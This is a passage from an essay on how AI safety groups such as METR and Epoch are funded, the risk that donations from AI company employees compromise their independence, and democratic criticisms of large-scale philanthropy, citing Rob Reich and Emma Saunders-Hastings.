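| Tarbell | Supports journalism about AI | Not from those that develop or deploy frontier AI | Not at present |

METR's written rule would let it take $1 million from an Anthropic engineer it never deals with. METR told Transformer that it is generally much stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Outsiders could trust this stricter practice more easily if METR published it. Epoch's openness to company money matters less if Epoch only counts chips and publishes its methods than if it rates one company's models against another's. Transformer found no published policies from the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI on gifts from AI company employees.

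A newsroom or testing group that refuses gifts from AI company employees can still receive AI money indirectly. An Anthropic engineer, for example, can donate to a fund that later makes the group a grant. Tarbell has accepted money from Longview. Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, gets most of its funding from Coefficient, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. A group that wants to be independent has to ask its funders where their money comes from.

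Having many donors doesn't guarantee independence. If ten people each give $1 million to a testing group, no one of them can take away more than a tenth of its budget. But if all ten work at Anthropic, one report criticizing the company could lead all of them to stop giving. The group would be safer if it limited the total it takes from any one company's staff and received multi-year grants before publishing anything.

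Even perfect rules would leave donors free to choose which groups to fund. Transformer quotes a commenter who expects donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". They might give generously to groups that help companies manage risk and nothing to groups that want the companies to stop. The friendlier groups would then grow and the others would not, even if no group changed its opinions.

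Refusing money from AI company employees could leave much less checking of AI companies overall. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and strong critic of effective altruism, said he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's staff using their wealth to improve their own industry, which they understand better than most donors do. But he warned that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky. A sensible compromise is for AI company employees to fund research, training and computing power, while donors without AI shares pay for audits, investigative journalism and campaigns.

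### The democratic criticism

Some critics object to large-scale giving even when the donors are honest and choose well. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that big philanthropy is a form of power that calls for scrutiny as well as gratitude. People can vote out a politician or stop buying from a company, but they have no similar check on a foundation. The public also helps pay for the giving, because the tax deduction covers up to about 35 cents of each dollar given by a donor in the top bracket. A donor in the 12% bracket saves at most 12 cents on a dollar that is worth just as much to the charity.

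This worry dates back at least to the early 1910s, when John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation and offered to let a group of senior officials and university presidents veto new trustees. Congress still refused, and he got a charter from New York State that didn't include the veto.

Emma Saunders-Hastings, also a political theorist, focuses more on how giving changes relations between people. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), she argues that a gift can do good and still be objectionable, because it lets rich people decide matters that citizens should settle as equals, or manage other people's lives for their own good. On this view, a donor can't answer the criticism just by showing that the grants worked. In AI safety, the objection applies most strongly to grants meant to change laws, since a donor who pays for the think tanks that draft a country's AI rules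 may affect everybody in it. It applies less to funding a mathematics institute, which gives the donor little power over anyone else.

Reich does not want to abolish foundations. He thinks their lack of accountability can be useful, because it lets them take risks over a long period. Companies need profits fairly soon and politicians need to win the next election, so neither has much reason to pay for an experiment that may take 20 years or fail. A foundation can pay for it, and the public can then decide whether to adopt the results.

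Model testing fits this argument quite well. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. Governments later set up their own testing bodies, and Christiano became head of safety at the American one. A supporter would see this as a successful experiment that a democratic government then took over. A critic could answer that a small group of donors chose the idea and helped build the careers of the people who now carry it out for the state.

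The argument fits other AI safety grants less well. It depends on the public having time to look at the results and say no, but many donors give now because they think only a few years are left. A campaign to pass a law this year also isn't an experiment, because it aims to win. Donors who rely on Reich's defence should at least publish their grants and their reasoning, but many don't.

Donors can reply that the alternative isn't democratic either, because the companies that build AI answer mainly to shareholders. If donors withdrew, the companies would face less criticism and voters would gain no new power. This is a good reason to give, but it doesn't justify donors keeping all the decisions to themselves. Handing those decisions to the evaluators in an S-process doesn't fully solve the problem, because the evaluators answer to the funders and not to the public.

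In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let a panel of 50 residents, chosen to reflect the country's population, give away €25 million of her inheritance, which they divided among 77 organisations. A similar panel would struggle to compare two proposals for alignment research, but it could split a budget between areas such as preventing engineered pandemics, testing AI models and protecting people from AI-run surveillance, and leave grantmakers to find the projects. An AI safety donor who gives $10 million a year could try this with $1 million.
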